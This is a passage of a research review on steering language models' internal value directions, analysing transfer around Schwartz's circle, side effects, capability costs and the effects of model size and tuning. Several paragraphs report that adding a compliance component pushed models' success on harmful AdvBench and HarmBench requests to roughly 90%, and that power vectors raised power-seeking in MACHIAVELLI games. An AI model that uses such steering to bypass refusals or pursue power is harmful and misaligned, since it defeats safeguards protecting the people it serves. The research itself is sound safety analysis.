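LoRA-DPO beats steering by 0.041 without the prompt and 0.044 with it, and its reasoning scores are about a quarter of a point higher in both cases. These margins are modest, and steering has the advantage of needing no training run.

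Steering alone also does worse than the short prompt alone on both profile match and reasoning score. Adding steering to the prompt raises the match from 0.372 to 0.478, a more relevant result for a developer who can write prompts. It also lowers the reasoning score by 0.65 points, compared with 0.40 points for adding LoRA-DPO.

The loss of reasoning may be smaller than it looks. Human raters who scored some of the answers gave LoRA-DPO with the prompt an average of 3.88, while GPT-4o gave it 3.41. GPT-4o may give lower scores to advice that serves power or achievement, which was also the hardest kind to produce with these methods. The human raters saw no steered answers, so we don't know whether they would have scored those higher than GPT-4o did too.

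Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they want advice to express a person's priorities and are not trying to predict the person's choices. The correlation could therefore rise because the advice mentions independence more, even if the recommendation stays the same. The correlation also depends heavily on the automatic rater, whose scores correlated at 0.48 with human ratings.

Readers noticed much less change than one might expect from the correlations. On the 6-point scale, 51 people rated the target values 0.19 points higher in answers written with the short prompt than in unpersonalised ones. This study didn't include steering or LoRA-DPO either.

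Researchers could easily add a measure of decisions, because each scenario already comes with two short candidate answers, one for each conflicting value. A judge could record which answer each piece of advice supports, and researchers could report how often steering changes which answer the advice supports.

### Acting in a task

*BACH-V* tests the model's decisions as well as its judgements of events. The model reads a situation with two exclusive options, such as a treasure hunt or a piano lesson, and Zhang and colleagues measure the probability that it picks the option associated with a given value. Adding the value's direction raises this probability, and subtracting the direction lowers it.

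This is a change in what the model chooses, unlike a win in the dilemma test. But the researchers again removed the cases in which the unsteered model was nearly certain, so the remaining choices were the easiest to shift. By the earlier formula, a push that raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 73% would, in the opposite direction, lower a 99% probability of telling the truth to about 97%. We shouldn't expect steering to reverse choices the model is nearly certain about as readily as those it is undecided about.

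Han and colleagues also tested steering on a longer task than a single choice between two options. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that Alexander Pan and colleagues published in 2023. The player repeatedly reads a scene and picks the next action from a list, while the benchmark tracks power-seeking and ethical violations. The table gives the changes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct relative to the unsteered model.

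| Value steered towards | Type of vector | Change in violations | Change in power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | intrinsic | +9.0% | +6.6% |
| Power | prompted | +12.3% | +11.3% |
| Benevolence | intrinsic | -9.8% | -3.2% |
| Benevolence | prompted | -7.5% | -3.1% |

All eight changes have the expected sign. If steering had only damaged the model's ability to play, we would expect the power and benevolence vectors to move the scores the same way. The vectors were also constructed without using the games. These results are the best evidence in these studies that a value direction can change what a model does over many steps.

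Han and colleagues tested only one model and two of the ten values, and they did not report confidence intervals or results for random vectors. A relative change of 3% could easily be noise.

Vocabulary is another possible explanation. The prompted power vector makes words like "dominance" and "commanding" more likely at the model's last layer, which could favour any action whose description contains such words. But the intrinsic power vector favours business words such as "strategic" and "market" instead, and it still raised power-seeking by 6.6%, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to fully explain the effect.

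The angles between vectors would have predicted these results poorly. Han and colleagues compared their vectors with a published altruism direction and found a cosine of 0.23 for prompted power and 0.03 for intrinsic power, yet the prompted vector increased violations more. Han and colleagues suggest that prompted vectors are closer to the altruism direction because that direction also came from prompts that assign the model a persona.

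Han and colleagues produced the largest change in behaviour in their study by adding the component that the prompted vectors share, which makes a model more compliant. They tested it on AdvBench, a set of requests for harmful content, with a system prompt that encouraged the model to cooperate. The success rate of these requests rose from 27.0% to 89.0% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 13.3% to 97.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

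Refusing a harmful request is a value-laden choice, and steering reversed it most of the time here. The prompted vectors contain this component, so the intrinsic vectors are the cleaner test of whether a value changes a model's actions.

### Questionnaire shifts and game choices

Among these researchers, only Han and colleagues report both PVQ ratings and choices in games for the same model. On the English PVQ, intrinsic vectors raised the target value's rating by an average of 1.86 points, and prompted vectors raised it by 2.44. If the unsteered average was 2.92, as in a related test, these are increases of 64% and 84%. In the games, the intrinsic power vector increased power-seeking by 6.6% and the prompted one by 11.3%.

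The gap is large, but the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. The PVQ figures average over ten values, and their percentages would change if the scale started at 0 instead of 1. Many scenes in a game may also offer no way to gain power, so even a complete change of priorities might move the total only a little. A fairer comparison would use only scenes where the model can choose to gain power, apply the same vector at the same strength as on the questionnaire, and count how often the model's action changes.

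The vector with the larger effect on questionnaire answers may not be the one that changes choices most. Prompted vectors have the larger average effect on the PVQ. In the games, the prompted vector also has the larger effect for power, but for benevolence the intrinsic vector reduced violations by 9.8% and the prompted one by 7.5%.

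## What steering one value does to the others

If a model's values are arranged in Schwartz's circle, steering towards one should also change the others. For example, steering towards tradition should raise conformity and security, its neighbours on the circle, and lower self-direction and stimulation, which lie opposite. Most steering studies can't show this because the researchers score only the value they steer towards. Yu and colleagues checked a few related values when they steered towards care, but Abootorabi and colleagues ran the full test on Schwartz's list of values.

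### Measuring transfer

Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards each of their 20 values and tested it on questions about the other 19, which gives 380 results. Each question offers two answers, one that expresses the tested value and one meant to be neutral. A result is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the value. Each value had only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by about 5 points, and only averages over many pairs of values are informative.

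In the raw results, some vectors raise almost every value, and some values rise whichever vector the researchers add. The table uses invented gains to show how to separate these effects from the relationship between two particular values.

| Steered towards | Gain in tradition | Gain in stimulation | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Self-direction | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Column average | 7 | 3 | 5 |

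Steering towards self-direction raises tradition by 4 points and stimulation by only 2, although stimulation is its neighbour. But tradition rises easily in this model, by 7 points on average. To allow for this, we subtract the row average and the column average from each gain $T_{AB}$, then add back the overall average, which we would otherwise have subtracted twice:

$$R_{AB}=T_{AB}-\bar T_{A\cdot}-\bar T_{\cdot B}+\bar T$$

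For the effect of conformity on tradition, this gives 10 - 7 - 7 + 5 = 1. The residual for self-direction and stimulation is also 1, and the other two residuals are both -1. Neighbours now gain more than expected and distant values gain less, as Schwartz's theory predicts.

Abootorabi and colleagues compute two main transfer scores from these residuals. Continuous transfer fidelity multiplies each residual by the cosine of the angle between the two values on the circle, then takes the average:

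$$F=\frac{1}{380}\sum_{A\neq B}R_{AB}\cos(18^\circ\times k_{AB})$$

Here $k_{AB}$ is the number of steps between the values. If the example uses the rules part of conformity and the action part of self-direction, neighbours are one step apart and the other pairs are nine steps apart, so the cosines are 0.95 and -0.95. All four products are 0.95, so their average is too. A score near zero means the residuals have no overall relationship with the circle. Stronger steering gives a higher score if the pattern stays the same.

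Hierarchical transfer fidelity ignores the size of the effects. It is the rank correlation between the residuals and how close the values are in Schwartz's grouping:

$$H=\text{Spearman}(R_{AB},\,-d_{AB})$$

The distance $d_{AB}$ is 1 for closely related values, 2 for other values in the same higher-order group, 5 for values with no clear relation and 10 for values in opposing groups. Only the order of these four numbers affects the score.

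### Which methods transfer as the circle predicts

Both scores split the methods into the same two groups as the test of angles did. With methods that start from activation differences (difference in means, SAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer), steering one value changes the others as the circle predicts. Methods that search for a vector that produces the desired answers (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) score near zero.

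A further check averages the residuals at each of the ten possible distances and correlates these averages with closeness on the circle. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the correlations are between 0.33 and 0.83 for the methods based on activation differences, and between 0.08 and 0.20 for the optimised ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are between 0.43 and 0.99 for the methods based on activation differences, and negative for the optimised ones. With only ten distances, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the lower correlations are weak evidence. The negative correlations may also be too weak to support Abootorabi and colleagues' conclusion that optimised vectors reverse the circle in Llama.

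The researchers also say that the optimised vectors work about as well on the target value itself. The table gives the average gain on that value in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| SphericalSteer | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| OPT | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| BiPO | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| COLD-Steer | 5.5 | 7.5 |

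The claim is fair for OPT and BiPO in Qwen but fails in Llama, where three of the four methods based on activation differences gain more than twice as much as any optimised vector.

Abootorabi and colleagues describe the optimised vectors as shifting related values less predictably. Scores near zero could mean this, but a vector that raised every value equally would also score zero, because subtracting the averages removes a uniform rise. A vector that only made the model more agreeable could produce such a rise.

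The claim that steering suppresses opposing values has a similar problem. In the invented table, steering conformity raised stimulation by 4 points, but the residual for stimulation is still -1. Residuals add up to zero, so some must be negative even if no value falls. To show suppression, the researchers would need to report the raw changes for opposing pairs.

Shared arguments may also produce some of the transfer. An argument labelled with both tradition and conformity could help build the tradition vector and then appear in the conformity test. Unless the researchers removed such overlaps, scores for neighbouring values would rise partly because the test reuses arguments from the steering data. The transfer test is therefore less independent of the angle test than it seems.

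### Does fit to the circle predict transfer?

Abootorabi and colleagues pooled 14 results, from seven methods on each of two models, to find what best predicts transfer. Fit to the circle has a rank correlation of 0.84 with continuous transfer fidelity, compared with 0.78 for the gain on the target value. For hierarchical transfer fidelity, fit's correlation is higher by 0.18.

Fourteen results are too few to separate these predictors. Across the published figures, fit and target gain have a rank correlation of 0.82, so methods that fit the circle well also tend to produce larger target gains. An approximate test of the 0.06 difference gives a p-value of about 0.5. The 0.18 difference is more interesting, because stronger steering can't inflate the hierarchical score just by producing larger effects, but it comes from the same 14 results.

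Even the correlation of 0.84 mostly reflects the difference between two groups of methods. The expected rank correlation would still be 0.74 if all eight results from activation differences beat all six from optimised vectors on both fit and transfer, but fit and transfer were unrelated within each group. So the data support choosing a method that uses activation differences, but they are weak evidence that a slightly better fit brings better transfer.

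ODESteer is a more useful comparison because its target gain in Llama, 6.6 points, is within the optimised vectors' range of 6.0 to 7.5. Its transfer tends to fall with distance around the circle, while that of the optimised vectors does not. Target gain can't explain this difference, though the comparison covers only one method in one model.

### Causal graphs of values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from a model's answers which values influence which others. They tested Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT on 17 values from ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires. Achievement is one of Schwartz's values, but most of the 17, such as resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder, are not.

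To vary the answers, the researchers gave each model 100 training roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, plus an empty role. They paired each role with each of 25 sparse autoencoder features, amplified a hundredfold on the words "your values" in the prompt. This produced 2,525 sets of scores.

They then used the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of values. It deletes a link if the two values' scores are unrelated once it holds other values constant, then gives some of the remaining links a direction. For example, if resilience is related to achievement only through positive coping, the algorithm deletes the direct link between them.

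The method assumes that nothing outside the graph influences several values at once, which is doubtful here. Telling the model it is a nurse could directly raise both empathy and understanding, and the algorithm might then draw an arrow between them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that roles and features often affect several values.

The graphs were tested on 25 new roles and different questions. When steering changes a value, the values downstream of it in the graph should change too, and the others should not. The table compares the inferred graphs with a reference graph meant to represent human values. Each figure is how often the values changed.

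| Model and steering | Inferred graph: downstream | Inferred graph: others | Reference graph: downstream | Reference graph: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, SAE features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The inferred graphs have some predictive power, but many values they don't predict also change. The reference graph does worse than no graph, because the values it marks as downstream change less often than the others.

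Kang and colleagues conclude that models' values are organised differently from people's by comparing two models with a reference graph that GPT-4o wrote using Schwartz's theory and common sense. That theory doesn't specify which values cause others, and it doesn't cover most of this list. The result shows that GPT-4o's graph was a poor prediction for these two models. A graph inferred from people's answers to the same questions would be a fairer comparison.

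The researchers also say their graphs help reduce unexpected side effects. The graphs mainly make side effects easier to predict, which helps someone choose what to steer but doesn't remove the effects. SAE features seem more selective than role prompts. They directly steer about 4 values on average in each model, compared with 14.6 for role prompts in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. The rate of unexpected changes falls much less, from 56% to 51% in Gemma and from 47% to 46% in Llama.

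These findings don't really conflict with the transfer results. Abootorabi and colleagues test whether compatible values rise more than conflicting ones, while Kang and colleagues count any change, up or down. If tradition fell every time conformity rose, the causal graph could predict the fall perfectly, even though the fall would contradict the circle. The graph also shows only direct links, so neighbours on the circle may have no arrow between them. To find out whether the methods disagree, researchers would have to apply both to Schwartz's values in the same model and record the direction of each change.

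### Side effects that run one way

Steering value A may affect value B differently than steering B affects A, even though the cosine between their directions and their distance on the circle are the same in either order. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models from the Gemma and Qwen families and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours. These behaviours are assistant habits, such as conciseness and admitting uncertainty, rather than values in Schwartz's sense.

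Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours show a significant side effect. The median significant effect is 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering along random directions moves scores by about 0.007. When steering each behaviour in a pair significantly affects the other, the two effects have opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

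No symmetric measure can predict both effects in such a pair. Plain cosine similarity explains at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five variants explains 23%. The correlation of 0.84 in Abootorabi and colleagues' study is compatible with these results because it compares whole methods. It doesn't measure how well the angle between tradition and conformity predicts what steering one does to the other. Correlating the 380 transfer residuals with the measured cosines would measure how well such angles predict side effects.

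The values may turn out to be more symmetric than the behaviours. Ong and colleagues count the signs of the raw effects, so some of the asymmetry could come from behaviours that are easy to raise or vectors that raise nearly everything. Subtracting row and column averages would remove part of that asymmetry. But there is some evidence of lopsided effects among values too. In *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), targeting two opposed Schwartz values together often suppressed one much more than the other, as when conformity dominated hedonism.

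Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. From ordinary text, they learn a linear map $W$ that predicts a later layer's activations from those at the steering layer. They also train a probe $r_j$ to recognise behaviour $j$ at the later layer. The predicted effect of steering along $v_i$ is then

$$\hat M_{ij}=(Wv_i)\cdot r_j$$

Swapping the two behaviours changes both the vector and the probe, so the forecast can differ. Among the largest tenth of predicted effects, the forecast has the correct sign 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Researchers could apply the same method to Schwartz's values without steering the model first.

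Side effects on safety would matter more than most others. Ong and colleagues found that a vector's similarity to the refusal direction does not predict its effect on refusals. The compliance component that Han and colleagues tested on AdvBench had a similar effect on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, raising the success rate from 23.8% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They added this component by itself, so an ordinary value vector probably has a smaller effect, but it is worth measuring.

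### What steering costs

Strong steering also makes a model worse at tasks unrelated to values. Han and colleagues allowed a loss of just under 5 MMLU points when they set their steering strengths. For a model that answers 75% of questions correctly, losing 5 points means a net loss of one in fifteen correct answers. That is acceptable in an experiment but a large loss for a chatbot that people ask for facts.

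The gentler steering by Yu and colleagues lowered capability scores by at most 2.25 points in the models they checked. Both studies tested capability with multiple-choice questions, which could miss damage that builds up over a long answer.

When Abootorabi and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-9B-Base with difference in means, accuracy on the target values peaked at steering strengths between 15 and 20 and fell at higher strengths.

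Steering can also reduce fluency and impair reasoning, as Jin and colleagues and Poole and Jahanbakhsh found. Steering with SAE features did less harm on one narrow measure, how often a model's answer contradicted its own stated reasoning. Kang and colleagues found that this rate rose only from 18% to 20% in Gemma and stayed at 15% in Llama.

Steering one value can change others even when the answer is fluent. Ong and colleagues used each vector only at strengths that left the text intact, and still found side effects in at least a third of the pairs.

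### When steering works backwards

Steering can raise the average score and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some questions. If steering turns five of 20 answers towards tradition and two away from it, the gain is 15 percentage points, the same as if it had turned three towards tradition and none away. A user who asks one of those two questions gets worse advice than they would without steering, at least by the developer's standard.

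Kang and colleagues found that, among questions about the same value, about one in five changes was in the wrong direction. Han and colleagues report a case in which even the average moves in the wrong direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the intrinsic remainder lowers the Korean questionnaire score by 0.58 points, although it raises the score for free-form Korean answers by 0.26. Most developers would use the whole vector, which raises both scores.

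The most direct work on why steering is unreliable concerns other traits. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied difference-in-means steering vectors on 36 sets of two-option questions about assistant behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the steering vector.

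Suppose two examples of a trait give differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, -0.2). The steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, -2) give the same steering vector, but their cosines with it are only 0.45, so it represents those examples poorly. Researchers can calculate these cosines before steering, which would make them easy to add to studies of values. Researchers might find, for example, that security is hard to steer because examples about locking doors and examples about keeping a steady job give different directions.

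Braun also built vectors for each trait from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well overall. If the same is true of values, a researcher could change the angles between the vectors for tradition, conformity and self-direction by rewording the prompts, with little effect on how well each vector steers towards its own value.

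## Model size, pre-training and instruction tuning

A model could acquire its value directions during pre-training or during the later training that turns it into an assistant. Researchers have compared checkpoints of one model, models of different sizes, and base models with their instruction-tuned versions. These comparisons show fairly well when the directions appear, but most change several things at once, which makes the cause hard to identify.

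### Foundation directions during pre-training

Ai2, the developer of the OLMo models, has published 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 training steps from 0 to 36,000. Reblitz-Richardson trained the six foundation probes on each checkpoint and averaged the cosines between the probes' directions over the last ten layers.

| Training step | Average cosine between foundations | Probe accuracy |
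|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96% to 98% |

At step 0 the model's weights are random, the probes perform at chance, and the directions are almost unrelated. The sentences are the same at every checkpoint, so the component the foundations share must come mostly from what the model learns.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the layout of moral concepts in the model stabilizes by about step 2,000, while accuracy keeps improving until step 25,000. The geometry does seem to form first, but only slightly earlier. By step 2,000 the cosine had completed 89% of its rise to the peak, and accuracy had completed 78% of its rise to 97%. After step 5,000 accuracy changes by at most two points, or about two of the 96 test sentences at any one layer.

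After an early peak of 0.34, the cosine between the foundation directions falls to 0.29 by the last checkpoint and is about 0.26 in the finished model, so the foundations become slightly more distinct. Perhaps the model first learns that certain acts are bad and only later learns to distinguish between kinds of bad acts, but the cosines alone can't confirm this.

Part of the early rise may be a measurement effect. When a probe has little signal, its direction is partly random, which lowers its cosine with the others. If the true cosine were already 0.34 at step 1,000, noise making up 47% of each direction's squared length would lower the measured value to 0.18. Tracking how stable the directions are at each checkpoint would help separate this effect from a real rise.

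The later decline in the cosine, from 0.34 to 0.29, may be an effect of the random seed used to train the probes. In an earlier run, Reblitz-Richardson did not fix the seed, and the cosine jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28. Fixing the seed removed the jumps, but they were twice as large as the decline. Repeating the analysis with several fixed seeds would show whether the decline is real.

### Larger models fit the circle better

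Abootorabi and colleagues measured how well value directions fit Schwartz's circle in 14 models. They computed the directions using difference in means and measured the fit as the rank correlation between measured and predicted cosines.

| Family | Size in billions of parameters | Fit to the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | 0.25, 0.34, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Gemma-3 | 1, 4, 12 | 0.13, 0.30, 0.41 |
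| Qwen2.5 | 7, 14, 32 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.33 |
| Falcon | 7 | 0.20 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-4 | 31 | 0.38 |

The fit rises with size in all three families that have more than one model. If size made no difference and every order were equally likely, this would happen about once in 864 times, so the trend is probably real. But it doesn't hold for every measure. The gap between related and opposing values shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27 between the two larger Gemma-3 models, and by the same amount between the two larger Qwen2.5 models.

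Size may not be the cause, because developers often train larger models on more text. The model's generation seems to matter at least as much. Qwen3.5-2B fits the circle as well as Qwen2.5-32B, which is 16 times its size. The two generations could differ in data, architecture and length of training.

The comparisons between families are less well supported. Abootorabi and colleagues say that newer models typically fit better, and the rise from Falcon-7B to Qwen3.5-9B is consistent with this. But Qwen2.5-7B scores lower than the older Mistral-7B, and Gemma-4-31B lower than Gemma-3-12B. They also say that Qwen models outscore Gemma models of comparable size. That is true of the two 4B models, but Gemma-3-12B outscores Qwen2.5-14B, and Gemma-4-31B outscores Qwen2.5-32B.

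Llama-3.1-8B has two different fit scores, and the unexplained difference makes any ranking of model families doubtful. Its score of 0.37 puts it fifth in the table, but the 0.50 reported in the comparison of steering methods would put it first. A fresh sample of texts gave 0.53, so the choice of examples is unlikely to explain the 0.37.

Gemma-4-31B is much more capable than Qwen3.5-4B but fits Schwartz's circle of values slightly less well. Abootorabi and colleagues infer that fit is independent of a model's general performance. This one comparison can't establish that, particularly since fit rises with size within each family, and general ability usually does too.

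A simpler explanation of the size trend is that larger models represent the texts' meanings more accurately, which would bring neighbouring values closer together. Researchers could test this by running the text-embedding baseline with models of increasing size. If the fit rose in the same way, the trend would have little to do with values in particular.

### Larger models and the moral foundations

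Larger size does not bring the same consistent benefit to the foundation directions. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B separates moral posts from the comparison posts better than any other base model, with an average standardized distance of 0.59. The 14B and 32B versions do worse, and their directions often point the wrong way in the middle layers. In Llama-3.1, going from 8B to 70B makes little difference to separation.

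Within Qwen2.5, larger models reproduce the circle of values better but have worse foundation directions. Both can be true because the circle test compares directions made from the same kind of text, whereas the foundation test checks whether directions made from short vignettes also work on Reddit posts.

Reblitz-Richardson reports that the larger OLMo model represents morality more robustly. The test adds random noise to the activations until a probe's accuracy falls below 60%. The average noise needed was 10.6 in the 7B model and 5.0 in the 1B model. However, a layer that never failed was given the highest noise level tried, which was 100 for the 7B model and 10 for the 1B model, so the 1B model couldn't have scored above 10.

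The size of the activations also affects this test. OLMo-2 1B tolerated about 2.3 times as much noise as OLMoE, but only 1.2 times as much when Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the activations. Without the same correction for the 7B model, we can't say that its larger size made it more robust.

### A weaker circle after tuning, in one model

All seven base models that Yu and colleagues tested already have the foundation directions, so instruction tuning can't be their only source. It could still strengthen or weaken them. Abootorabi and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B and found that the circular arrangement of Schwartz values was weaker after tuning.

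| Source of the directions | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |

They call this "value geometry drift". With SAS, the gap between related and opposing values hardly changes (0.40 before tuning and 0.39 after), so the lower fit must come mainly from other changes in the order of the pairs. With difference in means, the gap falls from 0.39 to 0.26.

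The drop is large, but the study measures it in only one pair of models. The study tests only the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so its general claim about instruction-tuned models is based on a single Qwen model.

### Seven pairs with mixed results

Yu and colleagues tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and the effect of tuning depended on the model family. Tuning reduced the separation of all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. It raised the separation of care by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and of sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. The changes in Llama-3.1-70B were small, and those in the other Qwen models were mild and mostly negative.

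This comparison is slightly unfair to the tuned models because it uses the layer where the base model scored best. Even if tuning changed nothing on average, the tuned model would tend to score lower at that layer. When each model uses its own best layer, the Llama and Mistral models still improve with tuning, while the tuned Qwen2.5 models score lower than their base models or about the same.

Instruction tuning made the foundation directions in Llama considerably more consistent, and this result doesn't depend on choosing a layer. The share of layers in which the directions point the wrong way fell from 33% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version.

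The steering results show the same split. After instruction tuning, the slope of the MFQ-2 score against steering strength rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B. It fell in the four Qwen pairs, where the base model's slope was two to four times the tuned model's. Mistral's twentyfold rise is partly due to its base model's weak response to steering, which moved the score by only about 0.03 points at maximum strength.

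The appendix on Schwartz's values also reports the effects of steering from authority towards care, which should raise universalism and lower conformity. The table gives Yu and colleagues' slopes for both values.

| Model | Universalism, base | Universalism, tuned | Conformity, base | Conformity, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.19 | +0.35 | -0.23 | -1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.01 | +0.17 | -0.07 | -0.17 |
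| Mistral-7B | -0.06 | +0.21 | +0.06 | -0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.91 | +0.04 | -1.09 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.12 | +0.08 | -0.07 | -0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.58 | -0.02 | -0.20 | -0.01 |
| Qwen3-30B | -0.07 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +1.09 |

After instruction tuning, the expected effects grow in Llama and Mistral and shrink in all three Qwen2.5 models. The results for the tuned Qwen3-30B are hard to interpret because its MMLU score is near chance. Across all seven outcomes in the appendix, the models moved in the predicted direction 34 times out of 49 both before and after tuning.

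### Why a tuned model might seem harder to steer

The researchers chose the steering layer separately for each model. In their capability test, they steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14 both before and after tuning, but Mistral-7B at layer 31 before and layer 11 after, and Qwen2.5-7B at layer 18 before and layer 3 after. Llama-3.1-8B therefore gives the clearest comparison between the two versions of a model. In the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, steering at layer 3 hardly changed the MMLU score either, so it may have had little effect on anything.

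Another possible reason is confidence. Suppose steering raises the log-odds of each MFQ-2 rating over the one below it by $s$. If $p(t)$ is the probability of rating $t$, the expected rating $S$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{ds}=\sum_t p(t)\,(t-S)^2$$

which is the variance of the ratings. A model that gives all five ratings equal probability has a variance of 2. One that puts 97% on a rating of 4 and divides the rest between 3 and 5 has a variance of 0.03, so the same push moves its score about 67 times less.

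Tuning may have made the Qwen models more certain of their ratings without changing how they represent care or authority. The results on the political question are consistent with this, as steering had no measurable effect on the answers of the three tuned Qwen2.5 models. Publishing the unsteered models' rating probabilities would show whether this happened.

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the SAE features align best with fairness and loyalty, and in the tuned version with care and sanctity. Yu and colleagues attribute the shift to tuning. But the two versions' SAEs were trained on different data and use different rules for which features are active, which could explain some of the shift.

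### Is it tuning or Qwen?

The weaker circle could be specific to Qwen. It comes from a Qwen model, and in the larger set of pairs, tuning tends to weaken the Qwen models in particular. This evidence is indirect, because a model could keep a good circle while its foundation directions became less effective, and Yu and colleagues did not test Qwen3.5-9B. Still, I would not expect the result to hold for Llama or Mistral until someone has checked.

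Abootorabi and colleagues already have the texts and the directions for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, so they need only extract directions from the tuned version to check whether tuning generally weakens the circle. If it does, the fit should fall well below 0.50.

Even a clear difference between Llama and Qwen wouldn't identify the cause, because the seven pairs come from only three developers, whose models differ in both pre-training data and tuning. The base models' slopes also differ. In the table above, the universalism slope fell after tuning for the two models with the largest base slopes and rose for the three with the smallest. Measurement noise alone would produce some of that pattern.

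Researchers would have to tune the same base model in several ways to separate these causes. They could train one copy on example answers, a second on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers, and a third for the same number of steps on something unrelated to values, such as arithmetic. If the circle weakened as much in the third copy as in the others, further training of any kind would be enough to explain the drop. Repeating each kind of training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

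Comparing checkpoints saved during training would show at which stage a change happens. Isolating the effect of Qwen3's reinforcement learning stage for reasoning would also require different scoring. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't isolate this effect, because they score the probabilities of the possible answers and the model never writes out its reasoning.

At each checkpoint, researchers should test both the base model's original directions and newly extracted ones, at the same layer. If the original tradition direction stops working after tuning but a new one works as well as the original did before, tuning has moved the representation of tradition without weakening it. A developer who updates a model would then need to extract its steering vectors again.
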